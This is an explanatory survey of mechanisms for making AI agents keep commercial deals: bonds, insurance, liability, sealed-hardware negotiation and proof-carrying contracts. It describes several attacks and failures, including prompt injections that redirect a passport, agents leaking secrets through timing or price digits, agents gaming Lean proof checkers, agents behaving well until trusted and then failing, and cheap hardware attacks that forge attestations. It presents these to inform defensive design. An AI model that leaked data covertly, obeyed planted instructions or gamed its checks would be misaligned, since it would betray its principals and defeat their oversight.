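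In simulated database work, Recourse cut uncompensated harm by 49.8% (±12.6 percentage points) compared with permission checks and local repairs alone. In one comparison, uncompensated harm fell from 5,000 units to 2,470. Payouts accounted for 1,198 units of the drop, and the other 1,332 came from risky actions that the system did not carry out. An ordinary company holding the bonds under the same payout rule did exactly as well, so the blockchain is useful mainly if the two sides cannot agree on a company they trust to pay.

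Recourse also depends on somebody checking the claims. Suppose the claimant and the challenger each put up $100, the winner takes the loser's deposit, and checking a claim costs $10. Challenging is worthwhile only if the challenger is more than 55% sure that the claim is false. If checking costs $100, it is never worthwhile. More capable agents could write false claims that take longer to check, but they could also check claims more cheaply. When Bindschaedler and colleagues removed the challengers and let claimants exaggerate, losses rose about fivefold.

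A bond can also fall short when many claims arrive at once. In the tests, a bond of ten times the maximum payout covered eight simultaneous claims but not sixteen. Agents that run on the same model could easily fail together, because one flaw or planted instruction might affect them all.

High network fees also rule out small claims. At the illustrative prices Bindschaedler and colleagues used, settling an undisputed claim would cost $167 on Ethereum and $278 on Base, compared with a maximum payout of $1,000. At the much lower fees they measured on a test network, the same steps would cost about six cents. Recourse also doesn't cover leaked data or irreversible transfers, because nobody can undo them or reliably cap the loss beforehand.

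### Insurance for an agent's mistakes

A bond covers only what the operator can afford to lock up. An underwriter, a firm that takes on risk for a fee called a premium, can cover more. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, April 2026) presents the Agentic Risk Standard, which sets out rules for combining escrow with such insurance.

The standard treats an agent's fee separately from any money the agent needs to do its job. In one example, a user's assistant hires an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars for a fee of $2. The fee can wait in escrow until an evaluator has checked the result, but the $10 has to leave the user's account before then. An underwriter offers to insure the $10 for $0.20 if the hired agent puts up $1 as collateral. The assistant can release the $10 only if the user or the underwriter also approves.

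The premium depends on the estimated risk. Suppose an agent needs $1,000 to make a purchase, the underwriter estimates a 10% chance that the money will be lost, and the agent puts up $400. The underwriter would have to pay the other $600 if the money were lost, so its expected loss is $60. If it adds 50% for costs and profit, it charges $90.

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. When the underwriter charged only its expected loss, users insured about 45% of jobs, and their losses from failed jobs fell by 61%. When it charged twice that, users insured only 13% of jobs, and their losses fell by 24%. These reductions don't count the premiums users paid, so users' net savings were smaller. The underwriter went bankrupt at the lowest price, but charging 10% more kept it solvent.

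The simulation also tested an underwriter that missed every sign of risk. Premiums became so cheap that users insured 82% of jobs. Users' losses fell by up to 91% in such conditions, but only because the simulation let the underwriter keep paying claims after it ran out of money. In one run, the underwriter ended more than $67,000 in debt.

A dishonest agent could deliberately cause the same problem by behaving well until it had a low-risk rating, then failing on a large job. The simulation does not cover this because its failures are random. Someone who predicts failures better than the underwriter could also buy cover only when it was underpriced. Hua and colleagues consider estimating risk, not the payment rules, the main obstacle.

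### Who is legally responsible?

An AI agent is not a legal person, so its deals normally bind its principal. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets two electronic agents form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's website chatbot gave him wrong information about refunds. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

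The American act also lets a person undo a mistake made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent offered no chance to correct it. But because this rule covers mistakes that people make, it is much less useful to a firm whose own agent agreed to pay $1,500 for data worth $1,400.

A principal might also argue that it never authorised the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) produces evidence on this point in the form of signed statements called mandates. Hua and colleagues describe three kinds:

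- A cart mandate shows that the user approved a particular purchase.
- An intent mandate shows what the user allowed the agent to buy while the user was away, and within what limits.
- A payment mandate tells banks and card networks that an agent was involved.

An intent mandate that allowed an agent to spend up to $1,000 on data would also cover paying $1,000 for a worthless file, so in a dispute it would help the seller more than the buyer. AP2 does not itself provide escrow, refunds or a way to settle disputes. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent also records permission without providing a remedy, and x402 only carries out payments.

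Private arbitration could fill part of this gap. The American Arbitration Association introduced its Legal Context Protocol in June 2026. Firms can agree on an arbitrator, the governing law and the acceptable evidence before their agents start trading. Courts in most countries will enforce the arbitrator's decision under a 1958 United Nations convention.

Winning in arbitration does a buyer little good if an anonymous seller already has the money. The buyer is better off if the money is still in escrow and the contract names the arbitrator as evaluator, because the arbitrator can then order the refund directly. That would work under ERC-8183 if the arbitrator decided before the deadline, but for a $1,000 dataset the arbitrator's fee could take much of what the two sides stood to gain from the trade.

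## How can agents trade secrets without giving them away first?

A buyer that has read a secret can't be made to forget it, even if an arbitrator orders a refund. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, described the resulting paradox, in which a buyer doesn't know what information is worth until it has the information, and by then it has no need to pay.

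Suppose the $1,000 dataset is worth $1,400 to the buyer if it is good and $100 if it is full of duplicates. If the seller's agent lets the buyer's agent read the whole file, the buyer can keep a copy and decline to pay, but if it refuses, the buyer has to guess what the data is worth. Arrow suggested that buyers might go by the average value of similar information. If only one dataset in three is good, that average is about $533, which is less than the $600 it costs to supply a good one, so honest sellers would leave the market.

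A sample of rows helps a buyer judge a dataset, though the seller may pick the best ones. For a chemical formula or a trading strategy, any sample large enough to convince the buyer may give the secret away.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a file passes a test without revealing the file, solve only part of the problem. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Andrew Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a buyer who wants a forklift and receives proof that the item for sale can lift 10,000 pounds on very little gasoline, but the item is an elephant. A buyer that can't see the goods has to think of every question that matters, which is harder for a less capable agent. The proof can also give away too much. During the Second World War, learning that a nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped rival programmes even if they didn't learn the method.

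### Sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering a program while it runs. The processor keeps other software out of the program's memory and usually encrypts that memory. Current versions, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, can protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a shared server.

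An agent in another country also needs evidence that the right program is running on such hardware. Remote attestation supplies it:

1. When the program starts, the hardware records a hash of its initial state.
2. The hardware signs a report containing this hash, using a key that derives from a secret inside the chip.
3. The agent checks the chipmaker's certificates to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
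4. The agent compares the hash with that of the program it agreed to use.

The last step is like the comparison a contract host makes before a trader joins a contract, but here the traders rely on the chipmaker instead of the host's owner. A matching hash shows which program is running, but not whether the program is harmless. The Airlock, a design discussed later, also relies on attestation.

### Bargaining where nothing gets out

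Stephenson and colleagues propose using this hardware as a non-disclosure agreement that enforces itself:

1. The buyer and the seller each place an agent inside the hardware. The buyer gives its agent a budget, and the seller gives its agent the secret.
2. The seller's agent reveals the secret to the buyer's agent.
3. The two agents bargain over the price.
4. If both accept, the buyer receives the secret and the seller receives the money.
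5. If either declines, or an agreed time limit runs out, the program deletes everything.

In their model, a secret is worth *v* to the buyer, and the seller could earn a fraction *a* of that without the buyer's help. With no protection, the buyer can use whatever the seller reveals without paying for it. The seller therefore reveals nothing and earns *av*, and the buyer gets nothing. Inside the hardware, the agents split the gain from trade equally, which gives a price of

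*P* = *av* + ½(*v* − *av*) = ½(1 + *a*)*v*.

If the dataset is worth $1,400 to the buyer and the seller could make $600 from it elsewhere, the price is $1,000 and each side gains $400. Stephenson and colleagues prove that, with secure hardware and agents that serve their principals perfectly, the only equilibrium is for the seller to reveal everything and the buyer to pay this price. Both sides do better than they would without the hardware.

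The equal split is an assumption, and an agent that bargains better could get more. The model also assumes that the buyer's agent can tell what a secret is worth. Reading the whole file makes this easier, and the agent could check the file against its principal's confidential records, but well-made false data could still fool the agent.

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) describes a working server where a buyer sends a language model to inspect information before purchase. The model can buy advice from the same market before it decides. A weak buyer could use this to hire a stronger judge, but would still have to work out which advice to trust.

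### How valuable a secret can the hardware protect?

Stephenson and colleagues don't assume that one machine is safe enough for every secret. They suggest dividing the secret among machines from several providers, so that at least *k* of them would have to collude to recover it. If *k* providers collude, each gains 1/*k* of the secret's value, unless someone detects them, in which case each pays a penalty *C*. With a chance of detection *d*, collusion doesn't pay as long as

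*v* ≤ *k* × *C* × *d* / (1 − *d*).

The paper's example has five providers, any three of which can recover the secret. It puts the chance of detecting a breach at one provider at 0.5% and assumes that a conspiracy of three is easier to spot, which raises *d*, the chance of detection, to 4.4%. It sets the penalty at $7.5 billion, assuming that a provider caught cheating would lose its whole business in such hardware. The limit is then about $1 billion.

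That figure depends heavily on guesses. If conspiracies are no easier to spot than separate breaches, the limit falls to about $340 million. The limit is much lower for a single machine whose operator has little to lose. If the operator would lose $100,000 and the chance of detection is 0.5%, the machine can safely hold a secret worth only about $500, less than the dataset is worth. In the model, the seller reveals only part of a secret worth more than the limit.

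### Budgets and minimum prices

AI agents make mistakes, so the design prevents the buyer's agent from spending more than its budget and has the seller's agent reject any offer below its minimum.

Suppose secrets are equally likely to be worth any amount up to $1,000, and the correct price is 60% of the value. The buyer's agent aims for that price but misses by a random amount. If it offers too little, the seller's agent refuses and the trade fails. If it offers too much, the buyer overpays, but a budget of $600 limits by how much. Stephenson and colleagues calculate that a buyer without a budget loses money on average once the errors range beyond $400 in either direction. With the budget, that threshold rises to $600.

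These errors are random, but a manipulative counterparty would push them all in one direction. If the seller's agent could always talk the price up to $600, the buyer would pay $600 for secrets worth $500 on average. The budget would still cap the loss on any one trade, but trading would not be worthwhile for the buyer.

A buyer can also use its agent's budget to bargain. By giving the agent very little money, the buyer can credibly refuse to pay more and so keep most of the gain. Stephenson and colleagues reply that the seller could reveal only part of the secret, or insist on inspecting the budget first.

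### What a more capable agent can do inside

In most negotiations, a skilled questioner can draw out a secret and keep it. Here, the buyer's agent is supposed to see the secret, and the program deletes what the agent has learned if there is no deal. Questions can still reveal the other side's limits. *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (2026) warns that the timing and order of concessions may also show how close an agent is to its limit. If a buyer's agent works out that the seller will accept as little as $600, it can offer $601.

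Sealed hardware also doesn't prevent persuasion or prompt injection, because the agents must still read each other's messages. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested bargaining agents against a scripted counterparty that used deception and planted instructions. An agent that reached an agreement had not necessarily represented its user faithfully. Separate software should therefore enforce the budget and minimum price, so that a manipulated agent can't change them.

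The remaining danger is that an agent hides information in the decision it reports. If the buyer's principal can see to the second when the talks ended, an agent can choose among 3,600 moments in an hour and so pass on almost 12 bits. That is too little to copy a dataset but enough to reveal which of 3,000 companies is about to receive a takeover bid. A price in cents between $600 and $1,400 can carry about 16 bits, which a seller's agent could use to report something it had learned about the buyer.

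The program can close most of these channels by releasing every result at a fixed time, rounding prices and giving no reason for a refusal. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) describes a version that returns only the final agreement if there is a deal, and nothing otherwise. But a buyer can still learn from a bare refusal. If its agent is told to buy a company's results only if they are bad, the buyer can infer from a refusal that they are good. A buyer that sends in many agents with different instructions could learn more each time, so the seller would have to limit the number of sessions or charge for each one.

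The language models also have to run inside the protected hardware. If the buyer's agent sends its questions to a model on an ordinary server, the secret leaves the protected hardware along with them.

### Can agents tell when it is safe to talk?

A language model can't sense what kind of machine it is running on, so it has to rely on what it reads. Bottazzi and Park tested how ten models dealt with this, using simulated protected hardware. Each model acted for an inventor and answered an investor's questions about ten inventions. Another model scored how much each one revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

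| What the inventor's agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not running in a TEE | 0.30 |
| It was running in a TEE, with no proof | 0.45 |
| It was running in a TEE, and the attestation check passed | 0.47 |
| It was running in a TEE, but the attestation check failed | 0.09 |

All ten models revealed less after a failed check, but their responses to a successful one varied. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o revealed about 71% less than when it was merely told that the conversation was protected. A dishonest buyer could therefore get many agents to reveal more just by claiming protection. In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, Bottazzi and Park found that models formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate under this protection.

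A principal can avoid the first problem by having ordinary software check the attestation before the agent receives the secret. This check wouldn't make an overcautious agent speak more freely once doing so was safe, so some good trades would still fail.

### Attacks on the hardware

Attestation is only as reliable as the chips behind it, and researchers have repeatedly broken their security since 2025. In several attacks, the attacker inserts an interposer, a small circuit board, between a server's memory module and its slot. The attacker also needs control of the server's software.

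| Attack | Published | Cost of equipment | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Under €50 | Extract protected data from servers with older memory |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Extract keys, including some that sign attestations |
| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 | Tamper with protected machines and, on Intel TDX, forge attestations |

KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM, gave the first of these prices. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the keys extracted with TEE.fail also undermine Nvidia's protection for AI workloads, which matters if the agents run on Nvidia's chips. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that silently discards updates to memory, so the processor keeps using old data. The attack made a machine running an attacker's program pass attestation as a trusted one. In a secret trade, such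 a machine could copy everything while reporting it as deleted.

In a 2025 security announcement about TEE.fail, Intel said its protections still did not cover physical attacks of this type. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and planned no fixes. A real fix would require changes to the processor's encryption hardware, according to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026). An older Intel design for consumer computers resisted these attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance.

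Some attacks don't need physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes one on AMD's SEV-SNP that lets the software controlling a server read protected memory or forge attestation reports. *SKYFALL* describes another that leaks data from inside AMD's processors. An attacker can also redirect the connection without tampering with the genuine machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none ensured that the machine an agent checked was the one that received its data.

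Physical attacks matter most when the counterparty owns the machine. A buyer that rigged its own server with a $159 device could steal from one seller after another, so neither side should supply the hardware. A large cloud company's data centre is much harder to get into, but ordinary attestation doesn't show where a machine is or who controls it. Sakurai's remedy is for the cloud company to sign a certificate for each chip it manages. Checking the certificate takes a few milliseconds.

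This brings back some of the need for trust that the hardware was meant to remove. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, examines how blockchain networks responded to the 2025 attacks. Every network that published a response either already restricted who could supply machines or began to do so. The paper also warns that a government could secretly compel a cloud company to help it access the data.

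### Computing on pieces of a secret

Secure multiparty computation needs no trusted hardware. It lets several computers calculate a result from secret inputs without any of them seeing the inputs.

Suppose two agents want to trade at the midpoint between the seller's minimum of $600 and the buyer's maximum of $1,400. Each agent splits its number into three random-looking pieces and sends one to each of three servers. Each original number equals the last four digits of the sum of its three pieces.

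| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Last four digits of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's minimum | 4,812 | 7,135 | 8,653 | 0600 |
| Buyer's limit | 2,904 | 6,377 | 2,119 | 1400 |
| Sum on each server | 7,716 | 13,512 | 10,772 | 2000 |

The servers publish only their sums, which combine to 2,000, and half of that is the $1,000 price. Even two servers together can't work out either agent's number from the pieces they received. But the buyer can work out the seller's minimum from the price and its own limit, because no method can hide what the result implies.

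Addition is fast because each server can do it alone. In common versions of the method, multiplying two secret numbers requires the servers to exchange messages. If a calculation has 1,000 multiplications that each depend on the one before, and each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, the exchanges alone take 50 seconds. Comparing two prices takes few multiplications, but running a large language model takes an enormous number. The method therefore suits a fixed test of a dataset much better than an open-ended negotiation between AI agents.

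The servers' owners must also not collude, since all three together could reconstruct both numbers. The buyer and seller could run the calculation themselves, but then one would receive the result first and could stop before the other got it, the problem Even and Yacobi identified. Stephenson and colleagues therefore treat multiparty computation as an addition to sealed hardware, not a replacement. If each protected machine holds only a piece of the secret, breaking into one reveals nothing, whereas giving every machine a full copy would create more places to steal it from.

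## Can an agent be made unable to break its contract?

Sealed hardware can show which program is running, but a client that hires another company's agent also needs limits on what the agent does over many steps, such as paying suppliers, sending documents and making bookings. The bonds and insurance described earlier pay for damage after it happens. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose preventing breaches by requiring the hired agent to attach a mathematical proof to every action it requests. The proof must show that the action keeps to the contract, and a program checks it before the action takes place.

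The idea comes from *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997), in which a computer runs a stranger's program only if it comes with a proof of its safety that a small, fast checker can confirm. For a hired agent, the process works like this:

1. The parties agree on clauses that must hold at every moment, a goal that triggers payment, and conditions for ending the contract without payment. They write all of these in a formal language that a program can process.
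2. The agent goes into the Airlock, a closed environment whose code anyone can read. Both parties use remote attestation to confirm that the right code is running. The Airlock holds the money and documents, and the agent can affect the outside world only through an agreed list of tools.
3. To use a tool, the agent submits a request and a proof.
4. The Airlock works out what needs proving, checks the proof, and carries out the request only if the proof is correct. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent gets an error message and can try again.
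5. Once the agent proves that it has reached the goal, the Airlock pays. If the deadline comes first, the Airlock refunds the client.

Like a contract host, the Airlock enforces terms that both sides have agreed on, but it also confines the agent that does the work.

### Booking a trip

In the paper's main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange three nights of hotels and a visa. The family can't inspect the agency's agent, which may prefer hotels that pay the agency a commission. The contract has three clauses:

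- Spending commitments, including fees, never exceed €2,000.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

No formula can determine whether a hotel is good, so the parties appoint an expert whose verdict counts as true under the contract. Here the expert is an AI model that uses a fixed prompt to rate hotels from photos and reviews.

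The Airlock holds the passport and a €300 escrow for the agency's fee, which is separate from the travel budget. The agency earns the fee once it has confirmed bookings for all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa. The family gets the €300 back if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass.

In symbols, the hotel clause is

∀ (*h*, *n*, *m*) ∈ booked: rating(*h*) ≥ 7.

Each booking in the list gives a hotel *h*, a night *n* and an amount *m*. The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∈ means "in", so every hotel in the list must have a rating of at least 7.

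Ciliberto and colleagues follow an agent that tries to get around these terms:

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Book Hotel Belvedere, the agency's partner, for €260 | Rejected | The hotel has no rating |
| Rate Hotel Belvedere | Carried out | The expert gives it 5 |
| Rate Hotel Belvedere again | Carried out | The recorded 5 comes back |
| Rate Hotel Aurora | Carried out | The expert gives it 8 |
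| Book Hotel Aurora for €900 | Carried out | The rating and the budget both allow it |
| Send the passport to an address from an email | Rejected | Only the consulate may receive it |
| Claim the €300 | Rejected | The visa is still pending |
| Claim the €300 after completing the bookings and getting the visa | Carried out | The agent has reached the goal |

The email was a prompt injection that claimed to come from the visa office. The Airlock can't detect such attacks, but it doesn't need to, because the agent can't prove that an unapproved address is approved, whether it is dishonest or has been fooled. It also can't leak the passport some other way, because it never sees the contents and every tool that can send the passport records the recipient.

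The last step protects the agency. With the two-sided deposits described earlier, a buyer could refuse to sign until the seller granted a rebate. Here the Airlock pays as soon as it accepts the proof, without needing the family's signature.

### What each proof has to cover

The agent must prove that the clauses will hold throughout an action, regardless of what the outside world does or what the agent can't see. Each tool therefore comes with a model of everything that might happen while the tool runs. The model for booking a hotel has to allow for a confirmation, a refusal or no reply.

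Write D(*s*, *s*′) if the model allows an action to take the system from state *s* to state *s*′, and C(*s*) if state *s* satisfies the clauses. For every state *s* that satisfies the clauses and matches what the agent can see, the agent must prove that:

- D(*s*, *s*′) holds for at least one *s*′
- C(*s*′) holds for every such *s*′

The first condition is needed because an action that the model doesn't cover has no modelled outcomes, so it would be trivially true that all its modelled outcomes satisfy the clauses.

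The proof that the agent stays within budget uses worst-case arithmetic. Suppose the agent has already committed €1,100 and finds a room for €880, but the hotel may add a fee of up to 5%. The room could then cost €924, bringing the total to €2,024, which is over budget, so the agent can't book it even if the fee will probably be small.

The Airlock writes the statement to be proved, because an agent that wrote its own could prove something easier. An agent could also cheat by redefining a symbol so that the required statement becomes one that is always true. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which AI agents used this kind of trick in a system that accepted proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, a tool that compares submitted Lean proofs with the intended specification, guards against such tricks and against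 proofs that add their own axioms.

Circumstances can change while the agent is working on a proof, so each proof must allow for a set amount of change before the action runs. Between requests, the Airlock runs a control routine that can wait, correct a problem or end the contract. In another of the paper's examples, a company lets an agent run cloud computing jobs on a fixed budget, and the control routine always keeps enough money in reserve to shut them down. With a budget of €1,000, jobs that cost €10 a minute and a shutdown that takes three minutes, the routine can wait another minute only if the bill is at most €960. Waiting could raise the bill to €970, and the shutdown could then bring it to €1,000.

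### What the theorems guarantee

Ciliberto and colleagues prove several guarantees, all of which depend on assumptions about the system:

- The clauses hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, even in the middle of an action and whatever requests and proofs the agent submits.
- A contract that ends does so in exactly one way. Either it never started because the starting conditions weren't met, or it paid out after the agent reached the goal, or it terminated for an agreed reason.
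- If the contract has a deadline, payment or termination begins by then.
- If the Airlock's records describe the world correctly and the clauses capture the intended protection, the guarantees apply to the real money and documents too.
- All of this holds for any agent, including a malicious one.

Another theorem lets developers verify a payment tool and a booking tool separately and then combine them, as long as neither tool interferes with the other in ways the proofs didn't allow for.

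These guarantees rule out forbidden events but don't ensure that the work gets done. The agency's agent could do nothing for 30 days, and the family would get its €300 back but have no holiday.

### What both sides still have to trust

None of the assumptions concerns the agent's honesty or ability. The parties can therefore examine the system once and use it with any agent.

| What they trust | What it has to do | How it could fail |
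|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Accept only valid proofs | A bug lets the agent book Hotel Belvedere |
| Control routine | Start the contract only when the clauses hold, and keep them true between requests | The contract starts with the budget already overspent |
| Airlock's software and hardware | Run the published code and carry out exactly the action in the proof | Someone changes the recipient after the check |
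| Isolation | Stop the agent from acting except through the tools | The agent has its own login to the payment account |
| Tool models | Include everything that can happen during an action | The booking model omits a fee |
| Records | Match the world | A hotel gives away a room that the records show as booked |
| Expert | Give verdicts that reflect what the parties want | Flattering photos earn a bad hotel a 7 |
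| Clauses | Express what the parties meant | The hotels turn out to be in three different cities |

Accurate records are difficult to keep because they depend partly on outside companies. The Airlock records the maximum amount of each payment before sending the instruction. If it waited for receipts, the agent could make three €900 bookings before the first receipt arrived. The payment company's limit can't exceed the recorded amount, so the charge can't either, as long as the company enforces its limit. A hotel booking also depends on outsiders, because a digital signature can show that a confirmation came from the booking service but not that the hotel will keep the room. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties record who is responsible for each condition, what evidence supports it, and which risks they have accepted.

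The proof checker is easier to trust because it is small and many people use it. In Lean, a core program called the kernel checks every proof. A presentation by Lean's developers (2026) lists independent versions of the kernel in several programming languages, and comparing their results can reveal bugs that running one alone would not. If the Airlock requires several checkers to accept each proof, an invalid proof gets through only if every checker wrongly accepts it.

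The hardware attacks described earlier make it risky to let just anyone host an Airlock, especially the counterparty. Ciliberto and colleagues are too optimistic in arguing that anyone can host one because the parties check what is running rather than who runs it. If the contract covers confidential material, the agent's language model also has to run on a protected machine, as in the trades of secrets above.

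### Why a simple checker can control a stronger agent

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can quickly confirm that 89 × 97 works. Similarly, finding a proof may take a long search or a clever idea, but checking it only means applying fixed rules to each step. For some kinds of statement, no program can determine in every case whether the statement is true, but a program can still check a proof of a particular one.

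In a proof-carrying contract, the agent has the hard job of finding the proof. The checker only has to verify that proof, so it doesn't need to be able to find one itself, understand the agent's plan or judge the agent's motives. Unlike the AI judges described earlier, the checker can't be talked into changing its verdict.

A more capable agent can prove that more of its safe actions are safe, which makes it more useful to the client, but it still can't produce a valid proof of a false statement. A less capable honest agent might have more trouble, because it can't take a safe action until it has a proof. It can get help from a specialised proof-finding program, since the checker accepts a correct proof from any source.

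A more capable agent still has an advantage wherever the protection doesn't rely on a proof. It might notice an outcome that a tool model left out, or submit evidence that gets a better verdict from the expert. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest testing whether the expert can be fooled before signing, specifying what evidence it will see, and limiting repeated attempts to get a better verdict. A sale of the $1,000 dataset through an Airlock would still need such an expert to judge whether the data was accurate.

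### From theorems to working contracts

Ciliberto and colleagues have published a Lean 4 version of their definitions and proofs, so anyone can use a computer to check that the theorems follow from the assumptions. That check doesn't show that a particular payment company or hotel meets those assumptions.

The paper reports no tests with live agents. The travel session is an illustration, and its proofs are only sketches. Ciliberto and colleagues say that future tests should measure whether contracts capture the intended task, whether agents find proofs in time, and what resources the whole process requires. They add that the tests should count completed work as well as violations, because a system could avoid violations by rejecting every request.

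Finding the proofs is unlikely to be the main obstacle for contracts like the family's, because most of the proofs involve only simple arithmetic or a list lookup. AI systems can already produce much harder proofs. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes how Aristotle, an agent from the company Harmonic, fixed bugs in a library for arithmetic with very large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original.

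Writing the right clauses is harder. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifying what to prove and choosing the right models and assumptions. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested how faithfully AI models translate ordinary-language statements into Lean. With a single attempt, 20% to 33% of their translations were acceptable. With tools for searching and checking their work, 58% to 65% were. A mistranslated clause can still be valid Lean, in which case the Airlock would enforce something the parties never intended.

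### Comparison with permission systems

Other systems control agents with rules about which actions they may take. A prominent example is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025 to defend against prompt injection. It divides the work between two language models. One reads the principal's request and writes a short program that sets out the steps. The other reads untrusted material, such as emails and web pages, but can't use tools or change the steps. Separate software tracks where each piece of data came from and applies security rules before every action.

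CaMeL's rules can block a planted instruction that tries to change the recipient's address, an example given in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for prompt injection. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), agents using it lost relatively little usefulness.

| | CaMeL | Proof-carrying contracts |
|---|---|---|
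| What people specify | Which actions and data flows to allow | What must always be true, and what each tool might do |
| What allows an action | A rule permits it | The agent proves that it keeps to the contract |
| What the system ensures | Actions follow the rules | Every modelled outcome satisfies the clauses |
| Payment on completion | Not included | The agent proves the goal and gets paid |

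*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL's policies as "procedural and temporally local", which makes it harder to state requirements about a whole sequence of actions. It adds temporal logic, a formal language for describing how events may unfold over time.

Ciliberto and colleagues use the travel budget to show how a simple rule can be too strict. A limit of €600 a night would keep three nights within €2,000, but it would also reject a plan to spend €900 on the first night and €500 on each of the others, even though the total is only €1,900. Under a proof-carrying contract, the agent can choose any combination that it can prove is within the budget.

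A better rule could keep a running total and allow the same plan. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that a rule-based system can enforce the exact condition if someone has worked it out and a program can decide whether it is met. Some systems, such as FORGE, already have rules that depend on an agent's earlier actions. A well-designed rule system could probably enforce the three clauses of the family's simple contract just as well, with a simpler mechanism.

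Proofs are more useful when the safety of an action depends on hidden information or a long chain of reasoning. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that if no program can always decide whether an action is safe, any automatic rule that blocks all unsafe actions must also block some safe ones. They don't show how often ordinary commercial contracts are that complicated.

CaMeL also offers protection that the travel contract lacks. A planted message can't get the agent in the Airlock to break a clause, but it can influence which permitted action the agent chooses, for example by steering it to an overpriced hotel with a rating of 7. CaMeL is meant to limit this influence by separating planning from untrusted text. The two approaches can be combined, because the Airlock doesn't restrict how the agent inside it is built.

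*Agent Contracts* (2026) gives each agent a budget and automatically ends the contract if the agent exceeds it. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that stopping further actions doesn't prevent an overrun during one. For example, an agent with €50 left might take an action that costs €200 before the system stops it. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) applies mathematical checks to an agent's permissions. This could help a reviewer see what a proposed change to those permissions would allow, without requiring the agent to prove anything about each action.

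### When the stronger side writes the clauses

The Airlock enforces bad clauses as strictly as good ones. Even the short travel contract has gaps. It requires a hotel for each night but doesn't require the hotels to be in the same city. It also lets the agent pick the most expensive hotel with a rating of 7, so the agency can still favour a partner that pays commission. If the consulate refuses the visa, the family gets back the €300 but may still owe up to €2,000 for hotels. The contract also puts the agency at risk, because it can do everything right and still earn nothing.

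In a similar example from Ciliberto and colleagues, a contract requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't say that their dates must match. They warn that during negotiations, one side may propose clauses that are consistent but unexpectedly favourable to itself. An agency that writes hundreds of these contracts would know such gaps much better than a family signing its first.

The proposed remedy is a "formalizer" agent that would turn each party's wishes into clauses, explain them in plain language, and look for outcomes that satisfy the clauses but make no sense. It might show the family a trip in which the hotel booking begins a week after the flight home. However, a weak formalizer could miss a trap set by a stronger drafter, so the difference in ability would matter again before the contract began. Templates reviewed by experts would help more, as long as the other side couldn't slip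 in changes that the family's agent didn't understand.

A contract can also benefit both parties while harming everyone else. For example, two sellers could use an Airlock to commit to a minimum price, so that neither could undercut the other. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that some contracts should require extra approval or public disclosure.

The published design covers only one working agent under one contract. If the travel agency's agent hired another agent to handle the visa, the family's contract would not automatically bind the subcontractor. Ciliberto and colleagues leave subcontracting, and cases where several agents act on the same resources, to a second paper.

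## Do AI agents make good contracts and keep them?

Enforcement by an Airlock or a contract host helps only if the clauses are good. Several experiments in 2026 tested how well language models draft agreements, and whether they keep agreements that nothing enforces. An agent may write a sensible contract and then break it, or carry out a contract that leaves its principal worse off.

### Cooperation with and without enforcement

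*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, games where everyone does better if all cooperate but each player is tempted not to. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o, and each was told to maximise its own points. In the simplest game, the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the other gets nothing. The sale of the dataset is a similar game if neither side can see whether the other has kept its side of the deal.

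When the models played each game once with nothing to bind them, the recent ones defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned before answering, but GPT-4o cooperated in about half of its decisions in three of the four games. Tewolde and colleagues then added different arrangements to the same games. Their scale runs from 0%, where everyone defects, to 100%, where everyone cooperates.

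| Arrangement | How it works | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| None | The players meet once | 7% |
| Reputation | Partners change every round, and players see each partner's recent actions | 32% |
| Repetition | The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round | 59% |
| Mediation | Players can let a program with published rules choose for them | 70% |
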